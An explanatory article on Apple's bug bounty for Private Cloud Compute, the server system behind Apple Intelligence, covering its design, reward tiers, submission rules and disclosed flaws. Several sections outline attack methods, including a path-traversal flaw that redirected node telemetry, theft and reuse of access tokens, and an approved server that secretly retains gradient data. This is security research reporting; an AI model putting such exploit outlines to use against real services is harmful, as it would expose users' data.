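# Apple's bug bounty for Private Cloud Compute: categories, payouts and comparison with other AI bounties

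## What Private Cloud Compute is and why Apple pays people to attack it

Private Cloud Compute (PCC) is the server system that runs the more demanding features of Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI tools for iPhone, iPad and Mac. Apple pays outside researchers who privately report ways to break PCC's security or privacy. The maximum reward ranges from $50,000 to $1,000,000, depending on what the attack achieves.

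PCC exists because the largest models do not fit on a phone. They run in a data centre, and a model there has to read a request unencrypted to answer it. That rules out end-to-end encryption, which keeps messages on Apple's iMessage service unreadable even to Apple. When Apple announced PCC in June 2024, it still promised close to the same privacy, saying that nobody except the user, not even Apple's staff, can access what the user sends. This is an unusual promise for a company to make about computers it owns and runs, and most of the mechanisms described below follow from the attempt to keep it. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the technical post published with the announcement, sets out the design.

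### One email, from the device to the server and back

For *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) reverse-engineered Apple's software on Macs and iPhones and tested which features send data off the device. On macOS 15.4, the on-device model generated the short previews that Apple's Mail app creates automatically, but when a user opened a long message and chose Summarize, the request went to PCC. A background program makes that choice without notifying the user, and the researchers found no setting that keeps everything local.

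An app needs an entitlement to send text to PCC. An entitlement is a permission attached to a program in Apple's operating systems that lets it use a protected function or protected data. Apple can give the PCC entitlement to its own apps and restricts it for everyone else's. Dittmar and colleagues got around this restriction on a Mac by switching off some of the system's protections. PCC nodes, the servers that decrypt and process users' requests, run a pared-down relative of iOS and macOS that also uses entitlements. The $1,000,000 reward is for an attacker who can run code on a node with any entitlements they choose.

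The device also has to prove that it may use the service, without revealing whose device it is. An identity service first checks that the device is eligible and issues it a token. The device then uses that token to get a batch of one-time tokens, each meant for a single request. Both kinds of token rely on RSA blind signatures, in which all arithmetic is done modulo the signer's public modulus. The device encodes the token as a number m, picks a random number r, and sends m·rᵉ for signing, where e is the signer's public exponent. The signer applies its private exponent d and returns mᵈ·r. The device divides by r to get mᵈ, a valid signature on a token the signer has never seen. Apple can later confirm that it signed the token but cannot tell for whom.

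Next, a load balancer, the machine that spreads work across the data centre, offers the device a subset of nodes that are probably free. Before sending them anything, the device checks each node's attestation, which is cryptographic evidence of the software the node runs. The evidence contains measurements, or short fingerprints, of all the code on the node, and it relies on keys held in the node's Secure Enclave, a security processor that iPhones also contain. The device compares the measurements with the transparency log, a public, append-only record of the PCC software releases that devices will accept. It then encrypts the request so that only nodes with matching measurements can open it.

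The encrypted email now passes through a third-party relay. The relay receives the device's internet address but cannot decrypt the email, and the node that will decrypt it never receives the address. Dittmar and colleagues point out that this works only as long as Apple and the relay's operator do not share address information. A gateway at Apple's end checks the one-time token and lets the request through. The gateway and the load balancer have no key to the email because they are outside the trust boundary, which separates the parts of PCC that may handle readable user data from everything else. Inside the boundary, the node decrypts the email, checks the device's first token, runs the model, sends back the summary and deletes the data.

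### The five requirements

Apple's 2024 post derives this design from five requirements and illustrates most of them with an example of how an ordinary cloud service goes wrong.

The first is stateless computation. PCC may use personal data only to answer the request and may keep none of it afterwards, in logs or anywhere else. A new version of a service could add routine logging that accidentally captures sensitive text, and no outsider could tell. PCC nodes therefore have no general-purpose logging, and the only records that may leave the machine are specified and audited. Each time the Secure Enclave restarts, it also generates new random encryption keys for the node's data volume, which makes anything left there unreadable.

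Apple calls the next requirement enforceable guarantees. The promise has to hold for technical reasons, regardless of company policy, and it must be possible to analyse every component it critically depends on. Apple gives the example of a load balancer that decrypts traffic on arrival and records thousands of requests while engineers look for a fault. Even if PCC's load balancer recorded all its traffic, the logs would contain no readable email.

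"No privileged runtime access" concerns administrators' access to running servers. At a typical cloud service, staff can log in to live servers with broad privileges during an outage. They may accidentally copy user data while backing up a machine, and ransomware gangs steal administrators' credentials to copy that data deliberately. PCC nodes have no remote shell or interactive debugger, and they cannot load additional software while running.

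Non-targetability is meant to stop an attacker who compromises one server, perhaps by tampering with it in the supply chain, from steering a chosen person's requests to it. Apple accepts that a sophisticated attacker with physical access might extract data from a server as it processes that data, but the design tries to prevent the attacker from choosing whose data it is. The relay hides IP addresses, the tokens carry no identity, and only a few servers can decrypt any given request. To target one person, an attacker would therefore have to compromise the whole system, which Apple expects to be expensive and easy to notice.

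Verifiable transparency, the last of the five, uses attestation and the log to guard against an operator that shows researchers one piece of software and runs another. Apple commits to publishing each production release within 90 days of its entry in the log, or once the relevant software updates are available if that is sooner. For up to 90 days, then, devices may accept a release when only its fingerprint is public. Apple cannot later remove the log entry without detection, so a researcher who eventually finds a problem in that release can still prove that Apple had approved it for use.

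### What the bounty adds

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who privately report security flaws. For most products, the only benefits are that the company can fix the flaw before somebody exploits it and the researcher is paid for work that might otherwise earn nothing.

PCC's bounty also helps address a gap in the scheme just described. Attestation establishes which software a node runs, but not whether that software deletes the email. A program's behaviour cannot be determined from its fingerprint, and very few phone owners could work it out from the program itself. Somebody has to examine the published releases on their behalf, so Apple's 2024 post lists rewards for important findings among its commitments under verifiable transparency, alongside the log, the published software and the research tools.

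The reasoning is roughly that if capable people have the software, the tools and the chance of a million dollars, and serious reports remain rare, users have a better reason than Apple's word to believe the promise. How much better depends on how many people look and how well they can inspect the software. Dittmar and colleagues are critical of how well they can inspect it. Apple has released only part of the source code, and the compiled programs come without symbols, the names that make machine code legible. The builds are also not reproducible, so an outsider cannot compile the published source and confirm that it yields the program Apple ships. Researchers have to work backwards from the binaries, which is slow, but they do find flaws. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that Apple paid $150,000 for one found by the security company's own research programme.

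Outsiders also check PCC in other ways. An observer unaffiliated with Apple monitors the inspection of servers when they reach the data centre. The accounting firm Ernst & Young examined Apple's claims about its controls over PCC's provisioning system, which brings servers into service, for the year to April 2026. Its report accompanies Apple's *Management's Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026). Provisioning matters a good deal for the hardware attacks above, but auditing it does not replace having someone read the code that handles the email.

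### What Apple released in October 2024

In the weeks after the June 2024 announcement, only auditors and selected researchers could examine PCC. Apple opened the material to everyone on 24 October, in a post titled *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, and extended its existing bounty programme to PCC the same day.

The Security Guide, the main document in the release, explains how the components work and how the design should withstand various attacks. Apple also published source code for selected components under a limited-use licence. CloudAttestation builds and validates the nodes' attestations. Thimble includes the program on the user's device that sends data to a node only if the node's attestation is valid. A third component filters the logs that may leave a node. Publishing these first makes sense because a mistake in any of them could directly break a guarantee, but they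 are a fraction of what a node runs.

The Virtual Research Environment (VRE) is a set of tools that lets researchers run Private Cloud Compute (PCC) node software in a virtual machine on a Mac. At launch it required Apple silicon, at least 16 gigabytes of memory and a preview version of macOS. Researchers can use it to list the releases in the transparency log, check the log's consistency, and download and boot the software for a release. They can then send requests to that software, attach a debugger and alter the code to see what breaks.

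The VRE is a close but inexact copy of a real node. Software above the kernel, the operating system's core, runs just as it does on a real node, but Apple adapted the kernel and the boot process for virtualisation. A virtual Secure Enclave replaces the physical one, the Mac's graphics system does the computation for the model, and the models are demonstration models. A flaw in how a node parses a request should therefore appear in the VRE much as it would in production. A weakness in the physical chips or in how Apple has configured its data centres may not appear at all, although the bounty covers configuration errors and attacks from internal access as well as malicious requests. Apple describes the rewards as comparable to those for iOS.

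### The extension to Google Cloud

Until 2026 PCC ran only on Apple's own chips in Apple's own data centres. On 8 June 2026 Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that new Apple Intelligence workloads, including complex reasoning and tasks in which a model uses other software tools, would run on Google Cloud. According to InfoQ (2026), the Apple-silicon system continues to run alongside Google Cloud. The two companies have not disclosed the financial terms, the capacity involved or the regions. In July Apple introduced a prompt that asks users for consent before their data goes to Google Cloud, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple intros permission popup for AI features sending data to Google Cloud* (2026).

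The five requirements stay the same, but nearly all the technology used to meet them changes. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) describes the components from Google's perspective. Intel processors with a feature called TDX isolate a virtual machine from the computer that hosts it. NVIDIA's Blackwell graphics processors extend the protection to the hardware that runs the model, and Google's Titan chip attests to the integrity of the boot process. Apple and Google also built an open-source version of the host software so that outsiders can inspect it.

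Apple supplements this isolation with other protections. It requires that researchers be able to verify the firmware, host system and guest system, and it keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the PCC fleet. Where a compromised component could leak user data, attestation must use at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, so a secret flaw in one company's chip should not be enough to expose the data. Apple also retains control of the PCC software, and its devices accept only software that Apple has approved. Not all of the protections were in place at the start, but Apple said the Google Cloud version would gradually gain the full set over a summer preview period.

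This is a large new target for bounty hunters, and a VRE that imitates an Apple-silicon server on a Mac doesn't reproduce it well. Apple promised to publish all the binaries and provide public research tools. It also promised access, through the bounty programme, to live PCC nodes running in a research mode, which it had not offered in 2024. An updated Security Guide and details of the research programme were to follow later in 2026.

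Apple has published some of the guide. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), from a service that monitors companies' published policies, dates a substantial expansion to 7 July. The topics it lists from that version include tool-using agents, image generation, analysis of home-security video and fuller instructions for the VRE. No topic title or description mentions Google Cloud. A smaller revision followed on 14 August, and ConductAtlas still listed that version as current after its 21 October capture.

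Live-node access is harder to trace. As of 9 October, four months after promising general access, Apple had not announced it in its list of security research posts. The only post since the June announcement was about verified photography. Apple may have given selected researchers access privately, as it did in the summer of 2024, which would not appear on the list.

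## The five reward tiers and the rules for being paid

Apple bases the reward for a PCC report on the access an attacker needs at the start and the control or data the attacker ends up with. It lists rewards for five combinations of the two. The amounts on Apple's rewards page in October 2026 were the same as at launch two years earlier.

| Where the attacker starts | What the attack achieves | Maximum reward |
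|---|---|---|
| Remote | Runs code of the attacker's choice, with any entitlements | $1,000,000 |
| Remote | Obtains a user's request data, or sensitive information about the requests, outside the trust boundary | $250,000 |
| Privileged network position | Gets a user's request data out of the trust boundary, or other sensitive information about that user | $150,000 |
| Privileged network position | Runs unattested code | $100,000 |
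| No attack needed: Apple has made a deployment or configuration error | Data leaks accidentally or unexpectedly | $50,000 |

Request data is whatever a user's device sends to PCC for processing, such as a prompt or the text of an email. A privileged network position is a place, such as inside the data centre, where an attacker can reach or alter traffic that an outsider cannot.

Suppose a flaw lets an attacker copy the text of someone's email from the node that decrypted it. Reporting the flaw can earn $250,000 if the attacker can exploit it by sending requests from an ordinary iPhone. If the attacker must first control a machine inside the data centre, the report earns at most $150,000, presumably because so few people could get that far.

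### Remote attacks

For the $1,000,000 reward, the attacker starts with only the ability to send PCC a request, as any customer can. The attack must achieve arbitrary code execution, meaning that the attacker can run any code they like on the node, with any entitlement.

This combination is hard to achieve. PCC has a component that decodes images and video from users, and the Security Guide topics that ConductAtlas captured describe it as isolated from the programs that use the results. If a researcher took over this decoder with a malicious image, their code would still have only the decoder's permissions. To earn the $1 million, they would need at least one more flaw to escape the isolation and give their own program whatever entitlements they wanted. Apple has not published a reward for taking over the decoder alone.

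The $250,000 reward doesn't require running code. A malformed request that made a node include part of a stranger's prompt in its reply would qualify. The data has to leave the trust boundary, so a bug that only exposed a user's prompt to another program on the same node is a weaker case. The reward also covers "sensitive information about the user's requests", which is vaguer. That might include an attack that revealed the subject of a prompt but not its text, but Apple gives no examples for the PCC rewards.

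### Attacks from inside the network

An attacker who controls PCC's load balancer sees only encrypted requests. To earn $150,000, they would also need a flaw in the node, such as one that makes it answer a malformed internal message with decrypted text. The $150,000 tier covers sensitive information about the user, while the remote tier covers information about the user's requests. An insider who could link an anonymous request to a named person would therefore seem to qualify without reading the request.

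Unattested code is code that runs on a node but isn't covered by the node's attestation. Someone might earn the $100,000 reward by making a node run an extra program, from the data-centre network, while the node's attestation still matched the transparency log. Users' devices would continue to trust that node.

For an attacker who starts inside the network, running code earns less than reading data, whereas for a remote attacker it earns four times as much. This is probably because the $100,000 tier requires much less. The researcher has to show that the extra program runs, but not that it has any particular entitlement or can reach anybody's data. If they used it to copy out a prompt, they would meet the $150,000 description. Apple lists no higher reward for an attacker in this position, even one who gains complete control of a node.

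Apple's *Terms and Conditions* exclude research on Apple systems that do not face the public, and forbid interfering with other people's data or property without written consent, so researchers may not break into a data centre to try any of this. They can use the VRE instead, where they control the network around the virtual node and can act as a hostile insider. Sentry's researcher used the VRE to find the flaw that earned $150,000, so Apple evidently does not require a demonstration against its production servers.

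### Accidental disclosure, and the missing price for physical attacks

The $50,000 reward covers mistakes by Apple that expose data without an attack. Suppose Apple shipped a release whose log filter let through a field containing fragments of prompts. A researcher could find the mistake by reading the filter's published source code and then confirm it in the VRE.

When Apple launched the programme in 2024, it said the categories followed the most critical threats in its Security Guide, and named three. Accidental data disclosure corresponds to the $50,000 reward, and external compromise from user requests corresponds to the two remote tiers. The two privileged-network tiers cover only part of the third threat, "physical or internal access". Someone who opens a server and attaches a probe to its memory has physical access rather than a network position, and Apple does not mention this kind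 of attack in any PCC reward. It does offer a reward for physical attacks on locked devices such as iPhones.

Apple could still pay for a physical attack on a node, because it promised in 2024 to consider any issue with a significant impact on PCC, whether or not it fits a category. But a researcher can't know in advance how much Apple would pay. They would also struggle to develop the attack, since they aren't allowed to touch Apple's servers and the VRE has no physical Secure Enclave to probe.

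### How the wording has changed

In 2024 the top reward was for "arbitrary code execution with arbitrary entitlements". The current wording is "unsigned code execution with arbitrary entitlements within the Apple PCC software image", and both the word "unsigned" and the limit to the software image could narrow the tier.

Unsigned code is code without Apple's cryptographic approval. Attackers can sometimes succeed without it by combining fragments of programs that are already signed, which the old wording arguably covered and the new wording may not. The software image is the package of operating system and programs that a node starts from, so controlling a neighbouring machine would not be enough. Apple made a similar addition to the $100,000 tier, where the unattested code must now run "in the Apple PCC software stack". These distinctions did not matter much before PCC expanded beyond Apple's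 own hardware.

### Who pays for a flaw in Google Cloud?

PCC on Google Cloud depends on hardware from Intel, NVIDIA and Google. Apple's bounty guidelines exclude reports about third-party hardware, software or services and direct researchers to the manufacturer or developer. Reports about online services qualify only if Apple or an Apple subsidiary owns the service.

A flaw in Apple's own PCC code should qualify wherever that code runs, while a flaw in an Intel processor that affects all of Intel's customers looks like a matter for Intel. It is less clear whether Apple would pay if somebody used the Intel flaw to copy a PCC user's prompt off a Google server. The outcome would put the attack in one of the data-access tiers, but the guidelines appear to exclude it because the flaw is in Intel's processor.

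Apple's June 2026 announcement gives some reason to expect payment. Apple counts every component, from the firmware up to the application code, as part of PCC's trusted computing base, the parts its security depends on. Its promise of live research nodes would also be strange if flaws in the lower layers of those nodes earned nothing. The host software is even harder to classify because Google Cloud describes it as "co-engineered", so it is not clearly a third party's product.

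The published rules leave it unclear whether Apple would pay for flaws found in the Intel or NVIDIA layers, though the promised details of the research programme may clarify this. Until then, researchers who spend months on those layers take a real risk of not being paid by Apple. The same uncertainty applies, on a smaller scale, to the third-party relay, which PCC has depended on from the start.

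### What a report must contain

Apple pays only for the first complete and actionable report of a flaw, so someone who sends a vague warning can lose the reward to someone who later sends a full demonstration.

A complete report explains which protection the attack defeats, lists the steps to reproduce it, and includes a working exploit or a reliable proof of concept. A proof of concept may earn some payment, but Apple requires a working exploit for the stated rewards. If the attack combines several exploits, the researcher must supply the whole chain in both source and compiled form. Researchers can report one part immediately and submit the rest later, as long as Apple has not yet released the fix. The researcher with the malicious image could report the decoder flaw at once and keep looking for a way out of the isolation.

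The researcher may not tell anyone else about the flaw until Apple has released an update and published a security advisory. Apple says it resolves most reports within 90 days, and it normally decides on a reward only afterwards. A researcher who thinks Apple overlooked something then has three weeks to request a reassessment. Apple does not consider new evidence at that stage, except for a completed exploit chain, and it can expel people who repeatedly reopen closed cases.

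Meeting all these conditions does not entitle a researcher to payment, because Apple makes awards at its sole discretion. Apple said in 2024 that it would judge PCC reports on their quality, the proof of what an attacker could exploit, and the impact on users. It may pay $1,000 for a minor issue that it fixes out of caution.

The terms also waive Apple's usual licence ban on reverse engineering for good-faith work within the programme. PCC researchers need this waiver because they work largely from compiled programs. Former Apple employees and contractors, who include some of the people who know most about what an insider could do, must wait at least 18 months before taking part.

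### Bonuses and Target Flags

Apple adds 50% to a reward for a flaw unique to new features or code in beta software, and 100% for one that bypasses Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that restricts a device's features to protect people at risk from targeted spyware. The bonus is 150% for a flaw that meets both conditions. None of these bonuses applies to PCC's server software, because Apple says it has no beta releases and Lockdown Mode does not apply to PCC. A researcher can therefore expect at most $1 million, unless Apple grants its discretionary bonus for exceptional and novel research.

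The user's device may be an exception. The program that checks a node's attestation before sending data is part of the device's operating system, which does have betas, so a flaw newly introduced there might earn the beta bonus. It isn't clear which base reward Apple would apply the bonus to.

A Target Flag is a marker built into Apple's device operating systems that a researcher captures to prove a level of control. Apple has two kinds. For the Commpage flag, the system chooses random numbers at startup and stores them in memory that every program can read. To prove code execution, the researcher makes the vulnerable program jump to an address set by one of those numbers. The program crashes, and its crash log shows that the researcher chose where it went. The other flag is in the database of users' privacy permissions, and the researcher changes it to prove they can tamper with that database.

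Apple's Target Flags do not appear to cover PCC. Apple lists six operating systems that support the flags, from iOS to watchOS, and the one on PCC nodes is not among them. The PCC reward descriptions do not mention flags either. PCC researchers must instead write a detailed analysis of how an attacker could exploit the flaw. They also miss the faster payments for flag captures, which can arrive before a fix is ready.

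### The 2026 limits on reports

In June 2026 Apple capped the number of new reports a researcher can have open at once and introduced a 30-day cool-off period, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple caps security bug reports amid surge in AI-generated findings*. The limits drew little attention until August, when the *Financial Times* reported that they had blocked Bynario, a security start-up.

Bynario had used ChatGPT to find more than 50 macOS bugs in three weeks. According to MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026), it had sent Apple eight reports in 2025 and five more in 2026 before it hit Apple's submission limit. The findings it could not submit included an exploit that could give an attacker unrestricted access to a Mac. TechSpot's *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports* put the exploit's black-market value at up to $200,000. Apple has since contacted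 Bynario and begun reviewing its findings.

Apple says it limits the number of reports because AI-generated reports are increasing across the industry, which is believable, and that researchers can easily request a higher limit. At curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data, the share of bounty reports that identified real vulnerabilities fell from more than 15% to below 5% by 2025, according to TechSpot. But AI tools also find real flaws, and Apple credited Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex Security with some of the almost 90 fixes in iOS 26.6. The limit slows productive teams as well as careless ones, at least until Apple grants an increase.

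Apple may also stop processing reports for 180 days from anyone who repeatedly submits ineligible ones, including AI findings that no person has properly validated. After more than two such pauses, it may permanently remove the researcher. During a pause, Apple will still look at a report that captures a Target Flag or demonstrates the flaw in a fully packaged virtual copy of iOS or macOS. PCC has no flag, and the VRE runs neither of those systems. Taken literally, the rules would prevent a paused researcher from getting Apple to examine a genuine attack on PCC, even one worth $1 million.

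9to5Mac's *Security Bite* links the cap to earlier changes. Apple introduced Target Flags in October 2025, and by December it had cut several macOS rewards, including the one for a full bypass of the Mac's privacy permissions, which fell from $30,500 to $5,000. *Security Bite* suggests that Apple was preparing for a wave of AI-generated reports by paying less for shallow bugs and more for difficult exploit chains. This is an inference from the timing, but it would fit with Apple leaving the PCC rewards unchanged.

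### Complaints about refused payments

*No Bounty for Mysk* (Tsai, 2026) collects complaints from researchers who say Apple treated them unfairly. Mysk, a group that had already reported several flaws to Apple, reported a macOS bug in October 2025, which Apple fixed in March 2026. By Mysk's account, Apple then refused to pay because the report was a duplicate. Mysk finds this hard to believe because the bug was in all previous macOS releases and the discussions had suggested that it was new to Apple's security team. In another case, Apple at first denied that Mysk had found a problem in the Passwords app, then fixed the problem but said the work did not meet its bounty criteria.

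Others describe similar treatment. Lior Halphon says Apple paid and credited him only after he complained publicly, though he blames disorganisation rather than malice. Denis Kanonik says Apple always calls his reports duplicates, even when no money is at stake.

These are one side's accounts, mostly from social media, and none of them concerns PCC. Two people can independently find the same long-standing bug, and Apple pays only the first to submit a complete report. But the unpaid researcher cannot check that the other report exists or was complete, and PCC researchers have to rely on the same process. Mysk has said it will no longer submit Apple bugs through the programme.

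## What researchers have found and what Apple has paid

As of early December 2026, the largest PCC award on public record was $150,000, which Apple paid Drinor Selmanaj for a flaw in how nodes start up. Apple also paid a team at Ohio State University an undisclosed sum for reporting a way to steal the tokens that give a Mac access to PCC. No researcher is known to have earned the $250,000 or $1,000,000 reward.

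This record may be incomplete, because Apple's secrecy rule may still cover some flaws and researchers don't have to announce payments. Still, a researcher who earned a million dollars for breaking into PCC would have good commercial reasons to make it public.

### A flaw in the start-up program

Selmanaj is the founder and chief technology officer of Sentry, according to *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability* (Amir, 2026). The flaw he found, publicly identified as CVE-2026-20685, was in darwin-init, the first program to run on a node once the core of the operating system has loaded. Darwin-init fetches the node's configuration, downloads and installs the signed software bundles the node needs, and then restarts the system into its normal working state. It does all this as root, the account with full rights over the system.

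The bundles arrive as archives, single files that contain many others. The name of each file in an archive can include a path to a different folder, so a careful unpacking program rejects any name that leads outside the destination folder. Darwin-init had separate routines for Apple's own archive formats and a general one for everything else. According to Sentry, the general routine added each name to the destination folder's path without checking it, and did not turn on its archive library's protections against this. A crafted archive could therefore place files elsewhere on the node's writable storage. Programmers call this old and well-known kind of mistake path traversal.

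Two other checks could have stopped the attack. PCC has a function for validating the configuration of these bundles, but the function is empty in the source code Apple published. Darwin-init can also compare a bundle with an expected fingerprint, but the fingerprint is optional, so an attacker who supplied the configuration could leave it out.

The mistake was more serious because darwin-init writes to storage before the services that enforce the node's usual restrictions have started, and whatever it writes remains after the restart.

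An ordinary user cannot supply a node's configuration. In a real data centre, an attacker would presumably have to interfere with the systems that bring servers into service. Ernst & Young examined the controls on those systems. Selmanaj tested the flaw only in the VRE, so his work does not establish how hard interfering with those systems would be in production.

### What leaked

Selmanaj used the flaw to redirect a node's telemetry, the records it produces about its own operation. One of the node's logging services starts only if a configuration file exists on the writable storage. He put one there, and the node sent its telemetry to a server he controlled.

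Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes* lists what the records contained when the researcher ran test requests. They included identifiers for each request and the app that made it, the type of work, metadata that groups devices, the number of input and output tokens, and timings such as the delay before the reply began. Comments in Apple's source code reportedly warn against logging some of this information publicly.

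The text of prompts and answers apparently did not leak. Only ThreatCluster's *Apple's Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) states this explicitly, and it is an automated summary of press reports, which is weak evidence by itself. But the list in Cyber Security News includes no prompt text either, and redirecting telemetry can expose only what the telemetry contains. If someone had asked PCC to summarise an email, the attacker would have learned which app sent the request, roughly how long the message was and how quickly the model answered.

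That is still more than PCC should reveal. ThreatCluster notes that the records could help someone recognise the same user across several requests (fingerprinting). The device-grouping metadata makes this plausible, although Selmanaj is not reported to have done it.

### Why attestation did not reveal the change

A user's device would have trusted the altered node. According to Cyber Security News, the attestation correctly confirmed that the approved software was installed, but it did not measure the writable storage, which held the new configuration file. The altered node therefore looked identical to a clean one from outside, even while it was sending its records to a stranger.

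This gap is arguably more important than the path mistake that exposed it. Apple has publicly described the fix only as better validation of file paths. That closes Selmanaj's route to the writable storage, but someone who found another route might be able to do the same, unless Apple has also changed what the attestation covers.

### Dates and severity

Apple reserved the CVE identifier on 11 November 2025, according to the public record at MITRE (2026), which runs the CVE catalogue of known flaws. That date does not show when Selmanaj reported the flaw, because companies reserve identifiers in batches. Apple published the entry on 18 May 2026 and named PCC release 5E290.3 as the first with the fix. The $150,000 figure comes from Sentry's account, published on 31 July. Press reports in August gave the same amount, including *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple* (Belfiore,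 2026).

The flaw has a medium severity score of 6.5 out of 10. The score seems to come from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, although Cyber Security News attributes it to Apple. In MITRE's record, the score is in a part added by CISA, and Apple's own part contains no score. GCVE (2026), which reproduces the US vulnerability database's entry, also gives CISA's identifier as the source.

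CISA added its assessment about 43 minutes after Apple published the entry. It rated the loss of confidentiality as high and the loss of integrity (unauthorised changes to a system) as zero. The zero seems inconsistent with an attacker being able to write files as root. CISA was probably working from Apple's short description, which mentions leaked information but no file writes. If integrity were also rated high, the standard formula would give 8.1, so the published score probably understates the flaw's severity.

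### Why Apple paid $150,000 and not $1 million

Sentry's account does not name the reward tier, but CVE-2026-20685 closely matches the $150,000 tier. Apple describes both as involving an attacker with a privileged network position and a leak of sensitive information, and the award equals the tier's maximum.

If this inference is right, Apple seems to have paid the full amount for request metadata without any prompt text, which suggests that such metadata counts as "other sensitive information".

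The attack needed a network position, which ruled out both remote tiers, including the $1,000,000 one. Apple's operating systems check a program's signature and entitlements separately from the account it runs under, so writing files as root does not by itself give an attacker the code execution that the top reward requires. Selmanaj's demonstration changed the behaviour of a program that Apple had already approved, which is probably also why the $100,000 tier for running unattested code was a worse fit.

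### Stealing a Mac's access to PCC

The other finding known to have earned a bounty concerns the user's Mac. In *Too Private to Tell*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that an attacker could copy a Mac's PCC tokens, both the long-lived one and the one-time tokens obtained with it, and use them on another Mac. They called the attack Serpent and demonstrated it on macOS 26.

macOS kept the tokens in the login keychain, a store for a user's passwords and credentials. Malware on the victim's Mac could request them there, and macOS would then ask the user for permission. The attack assumes that the user clicks Allow, as many people probably would. After that, the thief can spend the tokens freely, because nothing ties them to the Mac that received them.

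In one test, the researchers used up a Mac's daily allowance, so Apple's service refused further requests. They then imported the victim's tokens and immediately regained access. An attacker could also exhaust the victim's allowance by repeatedly collecting and discarding one-time tokens. The victim would see only a message that Apple Intelligence was unavailable.

PCC's privacy protections also hide the thief's identity, so Apple cannot trace the misuse. The victim cannot cancel stolen tokens. In the researchers' tests, one-time tokens expired after about 12 hours, but the long-lived token lasted at least several days, and the thief could use it to get more one-time tokens.

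Apple assigned the flaw the identifier CVE-2025-43509 and paid a bounty, according to Zhou and colleagues. Neither they nor Help Net Security's *Apple Intelligence flaw kept stolen tokens reusable on another device* gives the amount. In macOS 26.2, Apple moved the tokens to a keychain that only programs with a restricted entitlement can open. According to Help Net Security, the researchers showed that an attacker could still get around this restriction with a kernel extension or by reading a program's memory, and Apple is working on further patches. The researchers argue that the lasting solution is to bind each token cryptographically to the hardware.

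This attack fits none of the five PCC tiers. The thief gains free use of the service and can deny it to the victim, but does not see anybody's prompts. Apple may have paid under its rules for macOS or at its discretion. The sum may have been modest, since Apple now pays at most $10,000 for flaws that affect only macOS, except for bypasses of Gatekeeper, the system's check on downloaded apps. It could have been larger if the higher rates from before the late-2025 cuts applied.

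### Token checks that Apple left unchanged

Dittmar and colleagues examined the same tokens by altering the ones on their own devices and seeing which requests Apple's production servers accepted.

| What the researchers sent | Result |
|---|---|
| Tokens taken from another Mac | Accepted |
| Expired one-time tokens | Rejected |
| A one-time token that they had already spent | Accepted two to five times, then rejected |
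| A long-lived token overwritten entirely with zeros | Rejected |
| A long-lived token with its signature, type and random number overwritten | Accepted |
| A long-lived token with its challenge or key identifier overwritten | Rejected |

To stop reuse, the gateway has to keep a record of every spent token until it expires. The researchers restarted their system and invalidated the long-lived token to rule out an open session or a newly issued token as the cause. A delay in sharing the list of spent tokens between gateway servers would produce this pattern, but the researchers did not establish the cause. Zhou and colleagues describe a one-time token as unusable after the gateway has accepted it once, but the deliberate reuse tests seem to be better evidence.

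The two teams agree that nodes do not enforce the signature that proves Apple issued the long-lived token. The code for the check exists, but Zhou and colleagues traced the problem to a setting that is off by default, so a request continues even if the check fails. They concluded that an invalid token would not stop a request, but Dittmar and colleagues found that an entirely blank one did. Production nodes evidently still check some of the token's fields.

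These gaps weaken Apple's limits on use and could undermine abuse controls that Apple may later build on the long-lived token, but an attacker still needs a valid one-time token to use PCC. Dittmar and colleagues also found that one device could fetch six long-lived tokens in a row before Apple's limits applied. They collected more than 60 across their devices and sent over 40,000 requests, most to measure how well Apple's model answers questions.

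Another finding concerns privacy more directly, because it could reveal which requests came from the same device, though not whose device it is. A one-time token contains a number that should be random, but Apple's software calculates it from a long-lived token. The software appends a salt, which is a random value stored with the one-time token, and then applies SHA-256, a standard fingerprinting function. Anyone who holds both tokens and the salt can repeat the calculation and confirm that the tokens belong together. Apple limits the risk by giving all three only to the node that processes the request.

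The same tests found some evidence in PCC's favour. The model's answers did not depend on earlier prompts, as one would expect if nodes keep nothing. But a node could store prompts without using them in later answers.

The researchers reported all the vulnerabilities to Apple before submitting their paper. Apple acknowledged the reports, thanked the researchers and clarified its documentation, but did not change the protocol or the checks. The paper does not mention a reward, and neither do Dittmar and colleagues' slides from a June 2026 conference.

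These findings do not fit any of the tiers well. Reusing a token gives someone extra requests but exposes no data. The link between the tokens comes closest because it reveals something about a user's requests, but that information stays inside the trust boundary, and the tiers require it to leave. The paper's criticism that outsiders cannot reproduce Apple's builds does not describe an attack. Apple could still have rewarded the token findings as issues with a significant impact, but its decision to leave the checks alone suggests it did not see them that way. The Ohio State attack, by contrast, had a victim, who could lose access to a service on their own Mac.

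### Approved software that keeps data

All these researchers looked for places where PCC behaves differently from its design. A harder case for a bounty would be a program that Apple has approved but that quietly keeps the data it reads. Husain and Nguyen (2026) built a small example of such a program in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, while studying Apple Reference Image, a system for verified photography that sends raw photographs to PCC for processing.

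Their two test servers resized photographs and returned them. One kept nothing, while the other also ran a training step for a small neural network on each photograph and saved part of the gradient, the numbers used to adjust the network. For the kind of network they chose, dividing one part of the gradient by another recovers the input exactly. The saved file was about 48 kilobytes, and they could use it to rebuild a 64-by-64-pixel version of the photograph with almost no error.

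Both servers passed the same attestation and transparency-log checks, and they returned identical images for all 27 test photographs. The checks were working, since the client rejected the second server's program when the researchers removed it from the log. Both servers had passed because the checks established which program was running, and the log listed both programs as approved.

Husain and Nguyen ran their tests on simplified servers they wrote in Python, not on PCC or the VRE, and they do not claim that Apple trains on anyone's photographs. They also put the program that retained data on the approved list themselves, whereas outsiders can inspect a real PCC release for this behaviour. If an outsider found it, Apple's reward list would offer little guidance, because the tiers cover attackers and Apple's mistakes, not a program that keeps data on purpose.

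## How the payouts compare with other bounties

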